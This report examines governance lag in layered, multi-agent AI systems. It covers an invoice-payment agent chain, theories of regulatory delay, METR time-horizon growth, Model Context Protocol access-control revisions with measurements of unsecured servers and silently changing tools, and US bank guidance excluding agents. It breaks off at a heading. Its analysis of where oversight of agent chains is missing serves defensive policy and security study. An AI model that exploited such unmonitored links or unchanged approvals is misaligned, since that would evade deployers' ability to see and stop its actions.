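# Governance lag in layered and multi-agent AI systems

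## Governance lag and the layers of an AI agent system

Governance lag is the time between when people begin to use a system's new capability and when a working rule or check covers it. People may begin using a capability well after a laboratory first demonstrates it, and a safeguard may not operate until years after a legislature passes a law or a committee publishes a standard. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. For example, car makers put millions of vehicles on the road before any government limited their exhaust fumes.

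In AI, the question of governance lag now arises mostly with agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, act through tools and respond to the results. Businesses use agents to write code, sort documents and answer customers. The parts of a single agent commonly have different owners. One company trains the model, another writes the software around it, and others run the services it calls on. Each separately owned part is a layer. Rules and checks for these systems have mostly come after the systems were in use, and each usually covers one layer. An overseer is a person, firm or authority that can see what some part of a system does and stop it. When a series of actions runs across several agents and services, every step can have an overseer even if nobody oversees the whole series.

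### The parts of an agent system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, divide an agent into three parts. The model takes in instructions and produces the next step. The harness is the software that runs the loop: it turns the model's output into an action, carries the action out and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or a planning aid. Without the loop there is no agent on this definition, only a program that answers once or follows a fixed path. ("Plan" is shorthand here. It means output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

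A tool is any action or source of data outside the model that an agent can call on, such as a web search or a bank transfer. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, and the two often belong to different companies. Agents and tool servers can exchange requests only if both follow a protocol, a published set of rules for the form and order of their messages. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for that use.

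A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's information or actions. Two agents that edit the same file form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange messages, because what one writes can change what the other does next. Agents are often connected more deliberately through delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and some of its own permissions. An agent chain is a sequence of actions in which agents and tools pass work, data or authority to one another.

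### One invoice, layer by layer

Suppose a furniture maker receives an invoice for €18,400 from a timber supplier, and an employee tells the firm's accounts agent to pay it. The furniture maker is the deployer. An AI developer hosts the agent's model, and a software vendor supplies the harness. The agent can look up suppliers in the firm's ledger through a tool server that an accounting-software company runs. It cannot move money, so it must delegate the payment to a payments agent, which belongs to an outside supplier and can call the bank's payment tool.

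The harness first sends the model the employee's instruction, the text of the invoice and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the timber supplier. The harness converts that request into a properly formed message and sends it to the ledger's tool server, which returns the supplier's record. With the record added to its input, the model outputs a second request, to hand the job to the payments agent. That agent receives a short task (pay €18,400 to this account by Friday) and authority to spend up to that sum. Its model and harness run their own loop and call the bank's tool, and the bank sends the money.

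| Layer and owner | What the owner can see | What the owner can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the AI developer that hosts it | The text that goes in and out at each call | The call, or the customer's whole account |
| Harness: the software vendor or the deployer, depending on who runs it | Every step of the accounts agent | The loop, between any two actions |
| Ledger tool server: the accounting-software company | One query with a valid credential | That query |
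| Protocol: the group that maintains it | No traffic at all | Nothing now; it can change the next version |
| Payments agent: its supplier | The handover message and its own agent's steps | The payment job |
| Payment tool server: the bank | Payer, payee, amount and credential | The transfer, until the money has gone |
| Deployer: the furniture maker | Whatever its own logs and contracts provide | Its own agent and its own credentials |

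Small choices in the set-up change these entries considerably. If the furniture maker ran an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers, the developer could not see what the agent did or stop it. The harness is the natural place for an approval checkpoint, where a person must agree before the loop continues, but someone has to turn the checkpoint on and read the requests that appear there.

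Suppose the invoice is a forgery that copies the supplier's letterhead and gives a new bank account. The ledger still holds the old one, but the accounts agent passes on the account number from the invoice. The accounting company has answered a legitimate query, the payments supplier has received a well-formed task within its limit, and the bank has received a valid credential and a payment order for an ordinary amount. Detecting the fraud requires comparing the invoice, the ledger record and the payment order. The furniture maker is the only party entitled to all three, and it will catch the mismatch only if it keeps the text of the handover and a person or program compares the records before Friday.

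One fix is to pass the whole invoice and ledger record along with the task. Reid and colleagues found firms doing something close to this in simple customer-service systems, where a router agent hands a query to a specialist agent with all of the original context. They judged that this left little room for miscommunication. Inside one company, this has almost no downside, but between companies it means giving a supplier documents that it may have no right to hold. Reid and colleagues treat the boundary that a link crosses as the central variable for governance and use it to define three tiers. A company fully controls a link between two of its own agents. A contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between two companies. A link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance at all.

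The same boundary matters after a loss, because someone must reconstruct the chain from the logs of up to six organisations to find where the payment went wrong. Each organisation recorded what it needed for its own purposes.

### Two accounts of why rules come late

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, gave the best-known explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma has two parts, one about information and one about power. While a technology is young, society could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has become part of how people work and earn, and "control has become costly and slow," as the book puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

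*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology becomes harder to control over time. People adjust their behaviour around a new product, and groups form with an interest in its continuing. The benefits of innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective, so those who gain are better organised than those who lose. Citing fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, the article adds that when the safe level of exploitation is uncertain, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range. On that view, interests shape what counts as known, so the information and power halves of the problem are not separate stages.

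The other account compares the speed of technological change with the speed of legal and institutional change. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, and several colleagues made the term "pacing problem" familiar in a 2011 book on emerging technologies and their oversight. Marchant attributed the gap both to statutes, which rest on a fixed picture of the technology at the time of drafting, and to the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them, which have themselves become slower. Two years earlier, Larry Downes had argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

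The two accounts overlap but imply different remedies. If the problem is slowness, faster procedures, temporary rules and delegated powers should help. These would not solve the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma, because even a legislature that could act in a week would still be writing rules for harms it could not yet describe.

Neither account implies that rules must come late or stay late. Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the record since then refutes the bleakest version of his argument. Regulation of cars and factories started late but largely caught up because, even when the machines were new, their risks travelled through flows of material and energy that scientists already understood. Advocates of control often lost at first, then won as the activity grew and the engineering of controls improved. The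 article adds that catching up later is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

According to the same article, the harder cases are those that involve newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond, or diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. An agent that pays invoices presents both easier and harder problems. Invoice fraud is an old crime, and accountants have long known to check a change of bank details by telephone. It is less familiar for a chain of firms to fail when each firm performed its own part correctly, and the ability to act through software on someone's behalf is a very weakly defined capability.

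### Five causes of lag

Together, the two accounts and the invoice give five causes of delay. Each should leave traces in a system's history, so the record of a particular delay can be evidence for or against it.

1. Knowledge comes only with use. This is the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. Where it was the main obstacle, no competent person had described the failure before it happened, and the safeguard followed fairly soon afterwards. A file of ignored warnings is evidence against it.

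2. The installed base resists change. The installed base is the equipment, software and habits already in use that a new rule must change, and adding a safeguard to a system already in use is a retrofit. The trace to look for is a split by age, with new installations getting the safeguard quickly while old ones run on under extensions and exemptions.

3. Interfaces need agreement among owners. The invoice suggests this one. A check that compares data from two layers works only if both owners change their systems in compatible ways, and whoever moves first pays at once and gains nothing until the others follow. Here one would expect to find firms with sound safeguards of their own and years spent on making them work together.

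4. Lawmaking and standard-setting take fixed time. Consultation, drafting, votes and transition periods use up months or years however urgent the matter is. If this dominates, easy rules should take about as long as hard ones, and emergency powers should shorten the delay sharply.

5. Those who could pay for safeguards do not bear the harm. The accounting-software company might add a warning about mismatched bank details for very little, but the loss falls on the furniture maker. The sign is a known and affordable safeguard that sat unused until a statute, a lawsuit or an insurer moved the cost.

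A resistant installed base and misplaced costs are easy to confuse because in both cases the record shows an owner declining to pay. If the work goes quickly once the owner receives money or faces liability, the incentive was the obstacle, but if it still takes a decade, the equipment was. Most delays will have more than one cause, and the useful finding is which one caused the longest delay.

### How far capability moves while a rule is on its way

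Assessing the pacing problem requires a measure of how quickly AI agents are improving. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

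In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. By May, the strongest models had exceeded the range the test could measure reliably, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On November 20, it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Faisal (2026), relying partly on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

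The effect on a slow rule is a matter of compound growth. Let L be the length of task that agents can handle when work on a rule begins, T the number of months before the rule takes effect, and d the doubling time in months. On the day the rule takes effect, agents handle tasks of length

L × 2^(T/d).

The AI Act took about forty months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. With T = 40 and a doubling time of d = 7 months, a round figure slightly slower than METR's long-run rate, the exponent is 5.7 and the multiple is about 52. Shorter doubling times give much larger multiples.

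| Months until the rule takes effect | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months (131 days) | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 times | 7 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 48 times | 102 times |
| 40 | 52 times | about 630 times | about 2,200 times |

The bottom right-hand cell multiplies a work week by 2,200, giving more than forty years of one person's labour. That is far outside anything METR has tested, so the cell should not be treated as a forecast. The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out how much time rulemakers have. If a rule has to be in place before task length grows fourfold, they have two doublings, which take 14 months at the slow rate and about seven months at the fast one, a deadline few legislatures could meet.

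*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and finds that the doubling time d changes by less than 10% in every variation. At T = 40 and d = 7, a 10% error in d would put the multiple between about 37 and 82. The horizons themselves are much less certain and can shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but a constant error of that kind doesn't change the multiple, because it affects the starting and final lengths equally. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, however, the doubling time itself could be wrong, which would change the multiple. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this bias.

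Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about two and thirty minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. The gain in ability behind a doubling of task length, or a 52-fold increase, depends on where on the curve it falls.

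In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The right d for a rule about office agents is therefore probably longer than 3.6 months, but nobody has measured it well enough to give a figure.

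### Why task length is not risk

Even with these corrections, the horizon does not measure danger. METR warns that the horizon is not how long an agent can run alone, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily job.

Paying an invoice takes a clerk a few minutes, so by METR's measure it is a very short task, well within the ability of old models. Yet one wrong payment can cost more than a week of bad code. The loss depends on the spending limit, whether the bank can recall the money and how quickly someone notices, none of which is a property of the model. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which makes sense for measuring ability. But each additional payment is another chance for the furniture maker to lose money, and a flaw in the accounts agent would affect every payment.

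Reliability is a further gap. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, a failure rate no finance department would accept for payments. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Averages also hide differences in reliability between tasks, which matter for oversight. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer that had tested it only on the first group would have thought it dependable.

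A low capability score does not mean an agent is safe. An agent with payment authority and mediocre judgement may well do more damage than a capable one, and a deployer can grant that authority in an afternoon. The arithmetic establishes only that a rule describing agents by what they could do when it was drafted will be out of date when it takes effect. Rules based on permissions, sums of money or whether an action can be undone become outdated more slowly.

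### Objections to the idea of lag

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has long objected to the picture of law racing to catch up with technology, because it implies that every new device needs a new law and that "technology" is the thing to regulate. She asks instead what has gone wrong with the existing law. New conduct may call for a new rule, or an old rule may be unclear in how it applies, cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose. In many cases nothing has gone wrong, because general law already applies.

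The invoice example partly supports her argument. Fraud was a crime before AI agents existed, and the furniture maker's contracts with its bank and suppliers bind it whether a person or an agent acts. It is unclear who bears the loss when one company's agent has passed its authority to another's, but settling that requires a much smaller legal change than a law on agents. Her argument also improves how the lag is measured. Counting the months from a product launch to the first statute with "AI" in its title would overstate the lag wherever an older rule already worked, and understate it wherever the new statute was not enforced.

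Others defend delay itself, because a regulator that waits learns which harms are real and avoids using its authority on imaginary ones. Waiting is most useful when the damage in the meantime is small and reversible and the rule would be hard to repeal. It is least useful when the number of systems in use is growing quickly, because each month spent learning makes it harder to act on the lessons.

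Rules made too early can also do harm. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the Act also covered the light motor cars that appeared some twenty years later, and Parliament did not free them from its main restrictions until 1896. By then the rule itself lagged behind the technology, and officials and habits had formed around it. A premature rule for agents could fail in a similar way. For instance, requiring human approval of every step would be bearable for one agent but meaningless for a chain that takes thousands of steps an hour.

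Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to keep mistakes easy to correct, not simply to regulate sooner. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error, managing entrenchment as it develops and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and skip these remedies. Some parts of an agent system are easier to correct than others. A deployer can often replace one model with another in days, but changing a protocol that thousands of tool servers have built on means changing all of those servers.

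### How firms deployed agents in mid-2026

For their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups that sell agents. Two patterns dominated. Internal agents helped staff with code, research or scheduling, where a person can review the output or a program can test it. Customer-facing agents had a narrow job and strict limits, such as turning submitted documents into structured records. "Multi-agent coordination by design is rare," they wrote. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The researchers found no firm that had deliberately connected agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Even the start-ups, which are more willing to take risks, mostly sold tightly limited agents.

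So the furniture maker, whose accounts agent delegated to another company's payments agent, was ahead of common practice that summer. In Collingridge's terms, connected agents were still in the early period, when control is easy but there is little evidence to guide it. The finding comes from conversations with a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, and it doesn't show how long that period will last.

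Agents working for different employees of one company already interacted through shared documents, calendars and code, which is enough to make them a multi-agent system. Suppliers were building agents into everyday office software, giving them to employees who had never set out to deploy one. Consumers had begun to use their own agents, such as the open-ended assistant OpenClaw, to contact firms' customer-service desks. A consumer needs no approval from a risk department to do this, and the firm may also have an agent answering.

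## The Model Context Protocol: access rules added after adoption

The furniture maker's accounts agent could look up a supplier only because its harness and the ledger's tool server followed the same protocol. The most widely used protocol for this job is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Its first version had no rules on who may use a tool server. The maintainers added access rules four months later and have revised them three times since, but anyone can still run an MCP server that accepts requests from strangers.

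### How an agent connects to a tool

Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a data source. Ten applications and twenty data sources could need 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each source needs only one, or 30 in all. This was the main argument of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The company also released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems at launch.

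In MCP, the application that contains the agent, such as a chat program or a code editor, is called the host. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that the host runs a separate client, a small piece of connecting software, for each tool server. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the form that inputs must take. The host adds this list to the model's input. The loop then runs as it did for the invoice, with the client carrying each call to the server and bringing back the result. The model relies mostly on the descriptions to pick a tool, so a change in their wording can change what the agent does.

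A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's computer. The host and server exchange text directly, and nobody can reach the server over the internet. A remote server runs on another computer, often in a data centre, and takes requests over the web. Anyone who knows its address can send it a request, so it needs a way to control which ones it accepts.

### Why the first version left access out

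At launch, MCP mostly ran locally. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described the first working version on the day it came out, in which users configured Anthropic's desktop app to start servers as extra processes on the same machine. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification stated that authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (deciding what the caller may do) were not yet part of the core. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods, and the maintainers invited suggestions for later versions.

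Developers took up the invitation in *Authentication*, a public GitHub discussion thread, where participants defended the omission on several grounds. One called access "essentially a solved problem" for local servers, because the user can put the necessary password or key into the server's settings. Another reason was that nobody had a good design yet. Someone evidently from the project's team replied that they had thought about it but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet." They had sketched their own scheme, noticed how closely it resembled an existing standard called OAuth, and concluded that there was probably something better to unite around. Others were proposing a quite different system of decentralised identifiers. One contributor wanted access control kept out of the protocol permanently, so that MCP would stay simple and work with whatever each company already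 used.

The argument about local servers is a good one, and Den Delimarsky, later a lead maintainer, also made it in *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a 2025 post on his site, den.dev. But it doesn't cover remote servers, and the first version of MCP could already run over the web. Anthropic promised in its announcement that tools for remote servers would come "soon". In the discussion thread, one developer who wanted to share a remote server with a team reported that the only immediate option was to put a separate gatekeeping program in front of it. The maintainers therefore knew about the need from early on, but they had no agreed solution. By waiting, they avoided committing thousands of developers to a home-made one, but they left the first people to build remote servers without a common way to protect them.

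### Four revisions in sixteen months

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program access to their account at another service without sharing the password. The person logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access. The server then issues the program a credential called a token, which the program sends with each request.

The Model Context Protocol revision of March 26, 2025 added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 and labels that let a server's owner mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The framework was optional. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation page states that remote servers supporting authorisation "should" follow it, a term that, unlike "must", permits exceptions in internet standards. Local servers were to keep reading credentials from their environment. OAuth was mandatory only for developers who chose to build a login system under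 the framework, though some later accounts describe it as simply mandatory from this date.

Delimarsky complained that the March design left developers to implement much of OAuth from scratch, although most of them "are not security experts". He and others proposed leaving the difficult part to established login providers, and the maintainers adopted this idea in the June 18 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool server now only had to check tokens, while a separate authorisation server, such as the one a company already uses for staff logins, could issue them.

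The June rules also tied each token to a single server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation page, a client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A server that calls another service must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. In the furniture maker's case, the bank's server must reject a token issued for the ledger. This is a sound safeguard for each link, but it does not connect the separate records along the chain.

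The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of November 25 let a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needed them. It also changed how an authorisation server identifies the program requesting a token. Earlier versions had recommended that unfamiliar clients register automatically. The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation page instead recommended that a client publish a description of itself at a web address that serves as its identifier. Automatic registration remained as a fallback for older systems. The same revision gave the project a formal governance structure, a year after launch.

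In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the maintainers called the next revision, due on July 28, 2026, the largest since launch. Most of the changes concern scale. Each request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can respond and a busy service can spread its traffic over many machines. The revision also makes the access rules stricter. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, a client may not reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server, and it must check the issuer's identity whenever the authorisation server's reply includes it.

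Authorisation servers "should" include their identity in the reply, but they don't have to. If a server leaves it out and has never announced that it would supply it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the identity compulsory in a later revision, and are giving the owners of existing login systems time to update them. Until then, the check works only where those owners have already done so.

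Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional and leaves the internal workings of the authorisation server out of scope. The people who run servers decide whether to require a login, whom to admit and what each user may do. There is a reasonable case for this, since local servers and servers that offer only public information don't need a login. The protocol's maintainers also see no traffic, so they could not enforce a stricter rule.

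### Who can see a call and who can stop it

The July revision does make one kind of oversight easier. Requests sent over the web must now state the request type and tool name in a header. A company can route all its agents' calls through a gateway, a checkpoint that inspects traffic, and allow or block each one by tool name without reading the contents. The revision also documents a convention for attaching a shared tracking number to related requests. If every server in a chain recorded that number, an investigator could match up their logs.

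With these, the furniture maker could see and stop every tool call its accounts agent makes, but still not those the payments agent makes. An authorisation server can also refuse to issue further tokens to a program, but only for the tool servers that rely on it.

The access framework also does not establish whether a server deserves trust. According to its charter, the protocol's authorisation group leaves server identity, provenance and signals of trust to separate work on the registry, the public catalogue where owners list their servers. A valid token shows that a caller has permission to use a tool, not that the tool does what its owner claims.

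### How many servers have a lock

Three studies measured the results in different ways. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for servers that were live on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested a smaller group. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) worked from the registry and examined source code without contacting the servers.

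| Study | Servers covered | Method | Finding on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers, found through two search engines for internet-connected systems | Sent the protocol's opening message and recorded how each server handled credentials | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed key, 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 of 640 confirmed remote servers, found through eleven sources | Ran security tests on working servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
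| Kraishan, August 2026 | 14,353 servers with readable code, out of 21,643 in the registry | Searched the code for known patterns | 9.57% appeared open to the network, or 6.83% after correction |

The first two figures count different things. A server that requires a fixed key (a long password issued by its owner) has authentication but no OAuth. When servers with fixed keys are included, 69.55% of the servers in the study by Zhou and colleagues had no OAuth, which is the figure to compare with Padilla's 91.8%.

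The remaining 22-point gap probably comes from differences in which servers each sample included. Padilla drew on internet-wide searches and on sites where developers share code and host demonstrations, and many of the servers were short-lived. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but it would also be expected if many of the servers were brief experiments. Selection may have raised the figure further, because an outside tester can examine an open server much more fully than one that requires a login. Both samples are also partial. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys could detect more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints.

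The registry Kraishan used includes many programs that people install on their own machines, and only 35.9% of its version records list a remote address, so the much lower figure does not mean that owners locked their servers over the summer. The method also produced false alarms. Of the 42 apparently open servers that Kraishan checked by hand, 30 were open, a precision of 71%. Adjusting for that precision lowers the estimate from 9.57% to 6.83%. Kraishan also could not tell from source code whether an owner had put a gateway in front of the server.

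Some of the open servers do not need a login. A tool that searches public documentation can be as open as a public website, and a demonstration with invented data can do little harm. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal system for customer records, which the company had left without a login by mistake. Anyone could query more than 5,000 entries with names, email addresses, telephone numbers and physical addresses.

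Delimarsky's rule of thumb was that an open server is acceptable only if its owner intends it to be open. Researchers can't observe intentions from outside, but they could count the open servers that can reach private data or make changes. None of the three percentages measures this. Padilla comes closest. Across the confirmed servers, he counted 687 tools that could run system commands with no access control, and there seems to be little reason to offer such tools to the public.

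Using OAuth does not guarantee that a server is secure, either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The sample was not typical, because it included only servers that allowed automatic registration, and the researchers had to exclude 316 that were behind strict company access controls. It therefore probably omits the best-guarded servers.

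### Why the servers change more slowly than the specification

The maintainers took four months to write the first access rules and less than three more to fix the main difficulty with them. The governance lag in the specification was therefore short, but working checks lagged much longer. In May 2026, fourteen months after OAuth entered the specification, two in five of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no check, though some of those did not need one.

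A new version of the specification does not affect a server until its owner installs new software and adjusts the settings. A January guide from Stack Overflow (2026), a site for programmers, described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that owners had updated only 40.9% of 8,060 servers within the previous 90 days. They also classed 21.9% as inactive for over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the protocol being about a year old at most. Of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues identified in May 2026, 46% still offered automatic registration, which the November revision had reduced to a fallback.

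The oldest way of connecting over the web is the clearest case. The maintainers replaced it in March 2025, but 308 of the servers in Kraishan's scan still declared it in August 2026. About 44% of them had at least one serious finding, compared with 12% of those using the replacement. A policy the maintainers adopted in July 2026 requires a feature marked for removal to keep working for at least twelve months, so the old connection can remain in use until mid-2027, more than two years after its replacement arrived.

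The policy has a sound purpose, since a sudden change would clearly break a lot of working systems. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software libraries, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth within the year. These figures include automated downloads, so they greatly overstate the number of developers. The maintainers admitted that even the July revision would require effort from some developers to adopt.

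Old servers are only part of the explanation. The registry's earliest record dates from September 2025, six months after the first access rules, so every owner could have followed those rules before listing a server. Some of the code may be older than its listing, but many owners must have built their open servers after OAuth was available. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, because the default settings often leave a server open and developers in a hurry keep the defaults.

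If Kraishan is right, the quickest fix is for the fairly small group of people who maintain popular templates to make new servers closed unless the developer deliberately opens them. That would protect new servers almost at once, without thousands of separate decisions. Servers already running would not change until their owners updated them.

### Tools that change after approval

Access rules govern who may call a tool. A company that connects an agent to a tool server also judges the tool itself, usually by reading its description and perhaps trying it out. That judgement holds only as long as the tool stays the same.

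Kraishan measured how often servers change by comparing successive versions of the 8,900 servers, out of 21,643 in the registry, that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but every identifier stayed the same. For 370 servers (4.2%), the name stayed the same but the host changed.

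These percentages apply only to servers with several versions. About 21% of all servers in the registry had changed. A rewritten description, by far the most common change, may only correct a spelling mistake, and Kraishan thinks most of the moves to a new host were routine. But the registry offers no way to tell a routine move from a change of control, and the protocol does not alert clients that have already installed the server. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so even a careful review could be out of date the same day.

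Tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input forms that a server sends to the model) matter most to an agent, but none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains them. An owner can therefore change what a tool does without leaving a trace in the registry, so Kraishan's count of changes is probably too low.

Suppose the furniture maker approves the ledger's lookup tool in January, when it returns only bank details that an accountant has confirmed. In March the accounting-software company changes the tool, intending to improve it, so that it returns the most recent details anyone has entered. The tool's name, address and description stay the same. The furniture maker's approval is still on file, but its agent no longer has the protection of the accountant's check, which the furniture maker was relying on when it approved the tool.

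The July revision lets a client subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed, which helps when tools are added, removed or given a new description. But the client has to opt in, and the notices come from the same server that made the changes. The software behind a tool can also change while the list stays the same, as in the ledger example.

Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions, publish machine-readable differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until the registry's operators make these changes, a client can store the address and exact software package that the user first accepted and warn the user if either changes. This works well for a local server, because the user keeps running the approved copy. For a remote server, the client can check only the address, and the owner can still change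 the software running there at any time.

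## Bank lending agents: every part passes and the whole fails

A company that connects its agent to another firm's tool server often can't see what the server does. A bank may own all its lending agents and test each one, yet still end up with a set of lending decisions that wouldn't have passed any test. US regulators have warned banks since 2011 about risks that arise from several models together, but their current guidance, from April 2026, leaves agents out.

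### What the regulators changed in April 2026

Banks use models to estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how to build, test and oversee these models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers statistical models and simpler forms of AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving." If a lending agent calls an ordinary credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that decides what to do with the score.

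SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, which makes the exclusion less important. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models in an unsafe or unsound way. Under the footnote, banks should choose controls for agents through their existing risk-management and governance practices.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, also applies whether a person or an agent refuses the loan. The extent to which federal law covers unintended gaps between groups is disputed. The OCC stopped examining banks for such gaps in July 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that November to remove liability for them from the Act's main regulation.

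The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites public comment and often comes before new guidance. A month later, a client note from the law firm Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), still described the request as planned. By early December there was no sign that the agencies had issued it.

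The OCC published a framework for its own examiners on November 4 (OCC, 2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order, and describes sixteen areas that examiners may ask about. Examiners are to look mainly at the consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no enforceable standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

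The two documents differ on combined risk. In SR 26-2, the agencies call it sound practice to assess models both individually and together, because models interact and may rely on the same data or assumptions. In the November framework, the OCC lists interdependencies among the things a bank may consider but says banks are not required to add up the risks. The advice in SR 26-2 fits a group of agents better, but that guidance excludes agents.

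Regulators were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Banks can therefore expect examiners to ask about their agents, but there is no agreed standard for a good answer.

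### Whether agents belonged in the guidance

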